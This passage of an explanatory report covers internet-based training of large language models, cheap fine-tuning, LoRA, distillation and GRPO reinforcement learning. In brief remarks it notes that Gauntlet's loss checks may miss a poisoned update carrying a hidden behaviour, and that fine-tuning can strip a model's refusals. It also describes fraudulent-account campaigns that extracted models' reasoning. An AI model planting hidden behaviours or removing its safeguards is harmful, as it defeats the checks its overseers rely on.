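An open run has to deal with participants who submit broken, copied or malicious updates. Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet, in which a program called the validator decides whose work counts:

1. The validator assigns each participant some training data. Participants may share some of it.
2. After 30 training steps, each participant uploads its compressed pseudo-gradient to online storage that the others can read.
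3. The validator runs quick checks on everyone, such as whether they are still active and working from the current version of the model.
4. For some of the participants, it measures the model's loss on a small batch of text, applies the participant's update and measures again. The drop in loss is the participant's LossScore.
5. It repeats the test on text the participant was assigned and on text it was not. If the update helps more with the unassigned text, the participant gets a negative score.
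6. It combines the results into a running ranking and chooses the contributions for that round. Everyone downloads those and applies the same update.

Comparing assigned and unassigned text is meant to catch copying. Suppose an honest update lowers the loss by 0.003 on the participant's assigned text and by 0.002 on other text. Someone who copied that update would have been assigned different text, so the copy would probably lower the loss on that text no more than on any other.

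Testing every update on a lot of text would take too much compute, so the validator tests only some participants in each round, on small batches. Because each result is noisy, the ranking uses OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games, to rate each participant over many rounds. Gauntlet also rescales the updates relative to their median size so that no participant can dominate the model by sending a very large one.

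These checks are good at catching useless work. They offer less protection against an update that lowers the loss but also adds a hidden behaviour, because LossScore measures only how well the model predicts ordinary text.

Gauntlet also leaves some work unused. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, 7.5 more than the system used. Some of the surplus was deliberate, to have replacements ready when participants dropped out. If all of them did a full round of training, the network performed about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP, of which 4.8 × 10^23 went into the final model.

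### How good the model is

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, slightly above LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 (65.6), and K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in an ordinary cluster (65.5). By 6ND, LLaMA-2-70B took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so Covenant-72B reached a similar MMLU score with a little over half the compute. But LLaMA-2-70B scored higher on five of the seven tests, including HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage (84.3 compared with 80.6).

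Lidin and colleagues say the comparison is not fully controlled because the models differ in their data and training recipes. They attribute Covenant-72B's weaker results mainly to those differences and not to training over the internet, but the same differences could also explain its stronger results. Most of its training text came from DCLM, a filtered web dataset published in 2024, after LLaMA-2. Its developers finished pretraining on a selected mixture that included 27% instruction examples, 15% code and 13% mathematics. A fair test would train the same model on the same data both over the internet and conventionally, and Lidin and colleagues mention doing this only at small scale.

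So the comparison shows that the network produced a working model roughly on par with a good open model from 2023, but not how much training over the internet reduced its quality.

### The Pluralis run

Every Covenant-72B participant needed enough memory for the whole model. Pluralis instead split its model by layers, so a single consumer graphics card was enough to take part. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the company's 40-day run, which ended on 23 June 2026. (Pluralis-8B is a different model from the 8-billion-parameter one that Pluralis trained in 2025.)

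The model had seven stages. Pluralis ran the first and last on its own machines, and outsiders could join the five in between, each made up of four layers. Machines holding the same stage had to keep their parameters close together, so they averaged 5% of them every 20 steps. Averaging all the parameters took 400 steps. A new machine spent its first 400 steps receiving averages without contributing, and then 100 more warming up its optimiser. At the run's usual pace, it took about seven hours for a new machine's work to count.

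Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over the course of training. Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once and the loss rose, but it recovered within a few thousand steps. The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second, which is 63% of what a cluster of H100 chips with the same rated computing power achieves on a similar model.

Avraham and colleagues also report that the loss stayed close to that of a reference run in a data centre. The reference run used the same compressed activations and partial averaging, so the comparison shows that unreliable machines did little additional harm, but it doesn't measure any harm from those methods. The reference run also covered only the first 27,000 steps.

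Pluralis had set the learning rate to decline over 154,900 steps, or about 1.3 trillion tokens, but stopped training after 60,000 steps. Models usually improve as the learning rate falls towards the end of training, so this one is probably worse than it would have been if Pluralis had completed the schedule. Even by the measured figure, the run used only about half as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did in 2024.

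In September 2026, Pluralis tested a new version of its software on a 13-billion-parameter model. The company's project page, *What is Agora?*, lists 62.4 billion tokens for that run. It also lists 531.8 billion for Pluralis-8B, slightly more than Avraham and colleagues report.

### Claims of models with over 100 billion parameters

In March 2026, as Covenant-72B was getting attention, 0G Labs, a company that builds a blockchain for AI, disputed that model's record. 0G Labs (2026) said it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model, DiLoCoX-107B, eight months earlier over ordinary 1-gigabit internet connections. It called this the largest decentralised AI model on record.

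*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the claim, describes something much smaller. The researchers used 160 GPUs in 20 servers, with software limits to imitate slow links between the servers, and describe no independent participants. They trained the model for 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a small collection of Wikipedia articles.

They don't report how many tokens they trained on, but they give a speed of 3,728 tokens per second. At that rate, a month of training would cover about 10 billion tokens, and matching Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion would take more than nine years.

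The final loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for conventional training over the same number of steps. The difference is nearly 8%, about twice the largest gap between DiLoCo and conventional training in the scaling study by Charles and colleagues, though Qi and colleagues call it negligible. They report no benchmark scores. Their headline result is a 357-fold speedup over conventional training on the same throttled links, but that baseline ran at 10.4 tokens per second and nobody would use it in practice.

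The experiment shows that the method can run on a model of this size, but not that anyone had trained a usable 107-billion-parameter model over the internet. When 0G Labs made its claim, it also said it had started training the model again in public and promised to release the parameters and test results.

Orion-100B, from the company Macrocosmos, is a similar case, though its developers are more open about its limits. They split a 100-billion-parameter model across 48 A100 GPUs rented in five American data centres. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls the run a demonstration that the system works and reports that the company stopped it after 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. The network processed about 9,000 tokens per second, so it would have needed nearly four years to process as many tokens as Covenant-72B was trained on.

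Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used about 700 times less training compute. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor measure of how far training over the internet has come.

### Who supplies the machines

Contributors to Covenant-72B each needed a server with eight B200 GPUs, according to Lidin and colleagues, so the common term "volunteers" is misleading if it suggests people using home computers. Cruz, who works for a competitor, estimates that such a server cost about $50 an hour to rent in mid-2026, and describes the run as open to anyone in principle but to almost nobody in practice.

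At that price, the contributions that went into the model would have cost roughly $1.6 million. Each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, so processing 1.1 trillion tokens took roughly 93,000 contributions of about 21 minutes each, or 33,000 server-hours. Including the submissions that Gauntlet didn't use brings the total to about $2.4 million.

People supplied such expensive machines because the network rewarded them, so they were closer to paid suppliers than to volunteers. Gauntlet distributes the rewards as well as choosing contributions. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network whose members contribute computing power to AI projects. Lidin and colleagues partly credit the rewards for how quickly new participants replaced those who left.

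The Pluralis run was more accessible. Each machine needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of main memory and a fast connection, and more than half had an RTX 4090 or 5090, cards sold for gaming. But many of the machines were probably not in homes, because the median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, which is normal for a server and very unusual for a gaming computer. Pluralis says its runs combine home computers with machines from cloud providers and small operators who rent out GPUs.

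Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. On 19 May, before most outside machines had joined, its public dashboard showed the company providing 92% of it. Later, when the run was at full speed, Pluralis owned all the machines in the first and last stages, which provided 30% of the total. It also kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those were as powerful as its others, the company still provided more than half of the total. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

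Pluralis has commercial reasons to pay for this. It had raised $7.6 million by March 2025 (Weiss, 2025, *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*), and it plans eventually for contributors to own the models they help to train. Because each machine holds only one stage, nobody outside the network would have a complete copy, and the contributors could share whatever the model earned.

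Over the run, 612 different internet addresses asked to take part, but only 208 got in because Pluralis allowed only about 60 outside machines at a time. The training method limits how many contributors a run can use, since adding more copies of a stage makes it harder to keep their parameters in sync. In smaller tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, training got worse when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed each exchange.

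### How far behind the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4, a frontier model xAI released that year. Covenant-72B was still in training then, but its total compute also falls within the range Epoch AI gave for those runs. The gap in 2026 is unknown because developers of closed frontier models have not disclosed how much compute they used that year, and there are no public estimates.

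Epoch AI also estimated the speed of the whole network that trained Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than the largest AI data centres. That estimate seems about ten times too high. At that speed, the full training run would have taken only six days. The batch size and round length that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, which makes the largest data centres more than 4,000 times faster.

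The case for expecting runs over the internet to catch up is their rate of growth. Epoch AI found that the largest had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold per year, while frontier runs were growing about fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20/5, or 4, every year:

1,000 / 4^t = 1

t = ln 1,000 / ln 4 ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which would fit a 2,000-fold gap, approximately. Either way, training over the internet would catch up with the frontier around the end of 2030 or in 2031.

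But if the largest internet run kept growing 20-fold a year for five more years, it would be 3.2 million times bigger. Starting from Covenant-72B, that is about 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP. Epoch AI doubts that independent contributors could assemble anything close to that much compute, and it uses two earlier networks to estimate how much they might assemble.

Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. A training run at that speed for 100 days would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4. The same computers would probably train a model more slowly than this, because they would have to exchange updates, whereas in Folding@home they could work on separate simulations.

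Bitcoin gives a much higher ceiling. Its miners, who run the network's computers in return for payment, have equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre drawing about a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Mining machines can't train language models, so the comparison only shows how much equipment people will buy when a network pays them.

Epoch AI calculates that these ceilings allow runs 50 to 5,000 times larger than those of 2025, and concludes that the fast growth could last three to six years. That seems too long. At 20-fold growth per year, runs would reach the lower ceiling in about 1.3 years and the higher one in 2.8. Reaching them would take three to six years if runs grew fourfold per year, but that is the rate at which the gap with the frontier closes.

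The shorter period strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that parity is unlikely this decade. Even a network on the scale of Bitcoin would reach its ceiling in late 2028, when frontier runs would still be about 20 times larger, and the gap would then widen again. The internet run would also get less out of each FLOP, because low-communication training becomes less efficient as workers are added.

Growth may already have slowed. The largest run grew eightfold in about 15 months, from INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, or roughly fivefold per year. That is no faster than frontier runs have grown, although two runs are too few to establish a trend. The later runs by Pluralis and Macrocosmos were all smaller than Covenant-72B.

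Epoch AI still expects training runs over the internet not to fall very far behind the frontier, because better chips and training methods let each dollar of hardware do more training. Hardware is also plentiful in principle. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100 chips worldwide in late 2025, less than 2% of them in the largest single data centre. But the owners can usually sell that computing time to someone else, so a training network has to offer them something better.

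## How an existing open model is adapted cheaply

Few groups need to pretrain a model. The work that went into Covenant-72B would have cost roughly $1.6 million, and the resulting model is about level with a good open model from 2023, while much stronger models are free to download. Developers of these open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a model and train it further. Further training is cheap because it starts from what the model learned in pretraining.

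### Supervised fine-tuning

A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to answer questions instead. A developer collects prompts paired with good answers and trains the model to predict the answers token by token, with the same kind of loss and gradient as in pretraining. The updates are usually much smaller, so that the model keeps what it learned in pretraining. When Lidin and colleagues turned Covenant-72B into a chat model, their peak learning rate was 1/24 of the peak rate in pretraining.

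The fine-tuning used 14.8 billion tokens of conversations, code, mathematics and similar material, equal to 1.3% of the 1.1 trillion tokens used in pretraining. It took 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND formula, and would have cost about $22,000 at the speed and rental price used in the $1.6 million estimate. In the second of two stages, a fifth of the data was ordinary web text, which helps keep a model from losing its earlier skills.

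The resulting model, Covenant-72B-Chat, scored 64.7 on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, compared with 45.5 for the chat version of K2 and 40.7 for that of LLaMA-2-70B. On school mathematics it scored 63.9, well below the 79.0 of K2's chat version. Its MMLU score was 67.4, almost the same as the base model's 67.1, although the chat model was given five worked examples and the base model none. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have left the model's knowledge about the same.

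### Low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning all 72 billion parameters takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by leaving the original parameters alone and training a small addition to them. For each matrix of parameters W, the adapted model uses:

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. (Implementations also multiply BA by a constant.) Training changes only B and A, which together make up the adapter. The number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A, is the adapter's rank. In a model 8,192 wide, such as Covenant-72B, a rank-16 adapter for a square matrix has these sizes:

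W: 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 numbers

B: 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 numbers

A: 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers

The adapter therefore trains 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% of the 67 million in W. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix as large as W, so every parameter in W can still change, but not independently. At rank 1, every row of BA is a multiple of the same list of 8,192 numbers, and at rank 16 every row is a weighted sum of 16 such lists. B starts as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly like the one the developer downloaded.

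LoRA mainly saves memory. With AdamW, full fine-tuning stores a gradient and two running averages for every parameter, often at 32 bits each. These take 12 bytes per parameter, on top of 2 bytes for the parameter, so a 72-billion-parameter model needs about 1,000 gigabytes, or thirteen 80-gigabyte chips. If the adapters add 0.4% more parameters, LoRA needs about 148 gigabytes, which just fits on two chips. Both figures leave out the intermediate results that training also has to store. The adapter is only about 0.6 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, so one server can use a single copy of the base model to serve many customers' adapters.

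LoRA saves much less computation. Ordinary training uses 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and LoRA skips only the 2 that calculate how the loss depends on each parameter in W, because text and error signals still have to pass through the whole model to reach the adapters. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) puts LoRA's total computation at slightly more than two-thirds of that for full fine-tuning. The figure for the rank-16 example is 67.1%.

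Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells LoRA fine-tuning, also tested whether the smaller update produces a worse model. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512, choosing the best learning rate for each. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA with a high enough rank learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning. This required adapters on all layers, since adapters on the attention layers alone did clearly worse. It also required a learning rate about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning, which may explain some earlier disappointing results. With large batches, LoRA sometimes fell behind full fine-tuning at any rank.

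LoRA also fell behind when the dataset was too large for the adapter. Thinking Machines cites evidence that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that memorising ordinary text takes about 1 bit per token. A rank-16 adapter for a 72-billion-parameter model has about 280 million parameters, so it could store about 560 million bits, while memorising Covenant-72B-Chat's fine-tuning data would take 14.8 billion bits. This comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because learning useful patterns takes less capacity than memorising every token. Still, an adapter that suits a few thousand examples may be too small for a full chat dataset, and far too small for pretraining.

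The company has a commercial interest in these results, but others can check them. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, has published *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the experiments with free software.

### Distillation and the cheap reasoning models of 2025

Fine-tuning needs good answers, which are slow and expensive for people to write. In distillation, a stronger model, the teacher, generates them instead. The developer sends the teacher questions, discards poor answers, and fine-tunes a student model on the rest. For mathematics, the teacher's full working is more useful than its final answer alone, because the student learns to reason at length before answering.

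Two projects in early 2025 showed how cheaply an open model could be adapted. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models, and selected 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on those 1,000, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, that training run costs $10 to $21.

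On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, the original model solved 8 and the fine-tuned model solved 15. The fine-tuned model solved 17 when the researchers made it think longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Fine-tuning on 1,000 random questions from the same collection gave only 11 correct answers, so the selection mattered. Fine-tuning on all 59,000 questions gave 16 but took 56 times as much computing time. Each problem is worth more than three percentage points, so small differences in score mean little.

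The Chinese company DeepSeek used far more data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning six open models on about 800,000 examples, written mostly with the company's own reasoning model, R1. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training this version on them once would take about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about 860 hours on one H100 at a quarter of its top speed, which would cost $1,300 to $2,600 at the same rental prices.

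Distillation is now common among companies with much larger budgets. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, released in July 2026.

### Hosted fine-tuning in 2026

A small group no longer needs to rent or manage chips to adapt an open model. Thinking Machines sells a service called Tinker. Customers send training data and instructions, and the company runs the computation. Tinker trains only LoRA adapters. When the company announced that anyone could sign up without a waiting list, the models on offer already included one with a trillion parameters (Thinking Machines, *Tinker*).

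The table uses late-2026 prices from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* to estimate the cost of two jobs. The first resembles s1, with 1,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, read five times, for a total of 25 million tokens. The second uses as many tokens as Covenant-72B-Chat's fine-tuning.

| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Price per million training tokens | 25 million tokens | 14.8 billion tokens |
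|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion (8 billion) | $0.44 | $11 | $6,500 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion (27 billion) | $4.10 | $103 | $61,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion (16 billion) | $4.98 | $125 | $74,000 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion (40 billion) | $14.58 | $365 | $216,000 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | $32.00 | $800 | $474,000 |

Prices also depend on the maximum length of a passage. Training Kimi-K2.6 costs $4.84 per million tokens with passages of up to 32,000 tokens and $15.40 with up to 128,000. The last three models in the table are priced for passages of up to 256,000 tokens, so they look relatively expensive in this comparison.

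These prices include a markup. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing* on the blog of the cloud company Beam, estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw computing time for small models, and notes that the price for Qwen3-8B rose by 10% in July 2026. Small fine-tuning jobs were already cheap in early 2025. The main change since then is that a customer can run an s1-sized job on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters for $800, without the large cluster and engineers this would once have required.

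### Costs outside the final run

The $10 to $21 for s1 is the marginal cost of one more training run when everything else already exists, including a base model that Alibaba had paid to pretrain. Alibaba pretrained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens, which takes up to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a 32-billion-parameter model. At the same rental prices, and with chips running at a quarter of their top speed, that would cost $6 million to $12 million.

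The teacher's answers can also cost more than the training. According to Fortune, a million tokens of output cost $0.87 from DeepSeek V4, $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $50 from Anthropic's Fable in July 2026. At those prices, 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost about $3,500, $60,000 or $200,000. Training a 32-billion-parameter student for one pass over those answers costs less than even the lowest of these amounts. The developer also pays for the answers it throws away.

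Experiments can take far more compute than the final training run. The s1 team needed 7 chip-hours for its final model, but the comparison run on all 59,000 questions took 394. Large developers show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. Over roughly the following year, the estimated share was 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax, or about 12% without its video models, and 12.3% at Z.ai, also Chinese. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The sample includes only three companies, and the estimates are uncertain.

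Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to put a larger share of their spending into final training runs, because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. The saving is clearer for a group that only fine-tunes, because it gets the base model free and can often follow a published recipe. Marginal cost is therefore the right measure of what such a group can do today, but it greatly understates the cost of building the same model from scratch.

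### Does cheap tuning add ability?

The thousand examples in the s1 data could hardly have taught a model mathematics from scratch. They came to a few million tokens, while the base model had already been trained on trillions, including a great deal of mathematics. Most likely, the model could already do many of the necessary steps and learned from the examples to keep applying them, checking its work and trying again.

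Evidence from reinforcement learning indirectly supports this view. Thinking Machines found that even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning when a model learned mathematics from scores on its attempts. Its researchers argue that each attempt provides only about 1 bit of information, since the score shows little more than whether the attempt succeeded. Their run had about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which gives about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. That is enough to favour some of a model's existing methods over others, but very little for teaching it new mathematics. The evidence is indirect because the experiment measured how well adapters learn, and did not test which problems the base model could already solve.

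*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning lets models solve problems that their base models cannot. Models were given many attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. Even a model that succeeds on average once in 200 tries has a 72% chance of at least one success in 256. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often solved more of the problems. Training had therefore mostly made the models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve.

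By contrast, the same researchers found that a distilled student could solve problems that its base model failed even with many attempts, presumably because the teacher's answers contained methods that the base model did not produce by itself. DeepSeek also got better results from distillation. Its 32-billion-parameter base model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 when trained with reinforcement learning alone, while the version distilled from R1 reached 72.6%.

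So cheap tuning probably does both, in proportions that depend on the data. A small dataset mostly brings out existing ability, while several hundred thousand answers from a stronger teacher can add some. For the user, the difference may not matter much: a model that went from 8 correct answers to 17 is more useful either way. But it does matter for how far a small group can go, because its model remains limited by what the base model and the teacher can do. (Fine-tuning can also remove behaviour, including a model's refusals of dangerous requests.)

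### Dependence on other developers' releases

The quality of a cheaply tuned model therefore depends heavily on which models others release. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points.

Eight points is a larger gap than four months suggests, since it is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart. The scores are also imprecise. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, with a range of 148 to 159.

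The lag also varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026, so a group that needs the strongest available hacking ability is further behind than the general index implies.

Developers can stop releasing their models' parameters, and some already hold back strong models. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through the companies' own services, although both companies have released many open models. If all releases stopped, nobody could recall the copies already downloaded, and groups could keep improving them with better data and methods, but the base models would stop advancing. Closed models gained about one point per month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, an 8-point gap would grow to about 20 points in a year, less whatever better fine-tuning could recover.

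Pretraining a replacement over the internet would not close such a gap, because the largest attempt so far only matched models from 2023. Groups could fine-tune closed models where the owners sell that service, but the owners would control what the groups could train and could withdraw access. Groups that fine-tune open models through a hosted service also depend on the host, though less so. Tinker retired Kimi-K2.5 in July 2026, and an adapter is useless without its base model, but a customer using an open model can move to another host.

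### The disputes over distillation

Open models may depend on closed ones. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were distilling its models. Later that month, Anthropic said that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract answers from its Claude models, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

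Anthropic objects to unauthorised distillation. It described distillation in general as legitimate and common, since developers often distil their own models into cheaper ones. Its terms forbid competitors from distilling its models, and it does not offer Claude in China. Liu (2026) reported in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations. He also noted that Anthropic used the case to argue for US export controls on chips, a policy it already supported.

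In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had found. Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used compression technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. His quoted comments don't address whether Alibaba used accounts it had no right to use.

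The argument became more heated after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused the company of large-scale distillation and of using banned Nvidia chips. Hours later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). Some researchers said the accusers had not shown evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

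0dev's *Moonshot AI Denies Distillation Rumors for 2.8-Trillion-Parameter Kimi K3 Model*, an anonymous summary, reports that Moonshot said K3 had an original architecture and did not come from distillation. An original architecture is little evidence against distillation, because a developer can train a model of any design on another model's answers. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation and called distillation widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

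OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI had found a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which is the most useful material for training a student model. The campaign began on 1 July. OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had shut the campaign down by 28 July. OpenAI said a core group was associated with Moonshot, but it was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to the same group. It also said Moonshot had not broken into its systems.

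The dates weaken the connection to K3. Requests made on 24 and 25 July came too late to help train K3, which was released on 16 July, though they could have helped with later versions. Only the first two weeks of the campaign came before the release, and most of K3's training was presumably over by those weeks.

However, the reported volumes are large enough to matter for post-training. OpenAI's 16,000 requests, if they succeeded, would have provided many more examples than s1 used. If the exchanges Anthropic attributed to MiniMax averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total 13 billion tokens, nearly as many as Covenant-72B-Chat's fine-tuning data. But that is only about 1% of a trillion-token pretraining run, so distillation cannot account for all of a large model's training.

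The evidence that Anthropic described, such as internet addresses and patterns of use, can show who sent the requests but not how much the answers improved any model. A model's own behaviour is also ambiguous. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but give this little weight because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

Florian Brand, an engineer at Prime Intellect, considers the concern overblown. He told MarketWatch, in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, that distillation is only a small part of the training process. His company builds on open models, so he too has an interest in the outcome. A small part of training can also have a large effect, as the AIME scores of DeepSeek's distilled models show. If Brand is right, open models would stay about four months behind even if closed developers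 blocked distillation completely. Otherwise, blocking it would put open models, and every group that fine-tunes them, further behind.

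## Reinforcement learning and the rising cost of post-training

Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from. Frontier developers have none, so they rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, which needs only problems and a way to score the answers. Distant machines can share this work more easily than pretraining, because most of it is generating attempts. But reinforcement learning can take far more compute than the fine-tuning jobs that cost a few hundred dollars on Tinker, and at some companies it has become a large part of the cost of a model.

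### Learning from groups of attempts

A common method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO ("policy" means the model in training). The model attempts each problem several times, and a program scores every attempt, or rollout. GRPO then rates each rollout by comparing its score with those of the others in its group.

Suppose the problem is to find how many positive whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The right answer is 24, and one of four rollouts finds it:

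| Rollout | Answer | Score | Score minus group mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 18 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 22 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each rollout's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The update makes every token in the first rollout more likely and every token in the other three less likely.

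This is crude, since rollout 4 may have reasoned well until a slip in the last line, and the update discourages its good steps along with the slip. The method depends on good steps appearing more often in correct rollouts than in wrong ones, so that over thousands of problems the updates reinforce those steps more than they discourage them.

The update also has to be small, because the rollouts came from the model before the update. For each token, GRPO calculates the ratio of its new probability to its old one and multiplies that by the advantage. Once a token from a good rollout has become 20% more likely (a typical limit), raising its probability further does not increase the training objective.

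The original formula has no such limit when a token from a bad rollout has become more likely. If the token's probability has risen from 1% to 50%, the ratio is 50, and multiplying it by −0.58 gives −29, which is enough for one token to dominate the update. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues found in *INTELLECT-2* (2025) that such cases made training collapse, particularly with larger models. They capped the ratio at 4, which reduces the −29 to −2.3.

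Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences in score. Suppose all four answers are right, but one loses 0.01 for being too long. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, and the long answer gets an advantage of −1.73, equal in size to the advantage of the only correct answer in the first example. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, leaves out this division for that reason, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

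If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Hard problems therefore take a lot of compute. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries will fail all 16 attempts in a group 85% of the time, so it needs about 108 attempts on average to produce one useful group. Very easy problems waste compute in the same way. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an unfiltered set of mathematics problems, its scores barely rose. They rose much more after the team removed the problems that were too easy or too hard for the model.

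### Why distant machines can share the work

In pretraining, all copies of the model have to exchange updates, but a machine can generate rollouts (the model's attempts at problems) on its own and send back only text and a few measurements. If 4,096 rollouts average 10,000 tokens each, their text takes up roughly 160 megabytes, while the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model take up about 64 gigabytes.

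Generating rollouts also needs much less memory than training. At the earlier byte counts for full fine-tuning, training a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 450 gigabytes, but running it takes little more than the 64 gigabytes for its parameters. One 24-gigabyte gaming card cannot hold that, but three together could.

The machines need new parameters after each update, and sending those over the internet takes time. Asynchronous reinforcement learning removes most of the waiting by letting machines keep generating rollouts with a slightly outdated model. The rollouts remain useful because a correct solution is still correct even if an older model wrote it. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that scores rose just as fast when the rollouts came from a model up to four updates old.

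### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect, the startup behind INTELLECT-1, used this approach in spring 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, starting from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. Outsiders generated the rollouts, and the company's own cluster calculated the updates.

For each round, the outside machines had to supply 16 answers to each of 256 problems. The company sent out new parameters through relay servers in an average of 14 minutes, at about 590 megabits per second. A home connection receiving 100 megabits per second would need 83 minutes, and by then the model would be several updates old.

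In the main run, a full batch of checked rollouts was ready about 29 minutes after each broadcast, and the training cluster took 21 minutes to train on it. The cluster would therefore have waited about eight minutes per round unless the machines generating rollouts had already begun the next batch, though Jaghouar and colleagues describe the overlap as nearly perfect.

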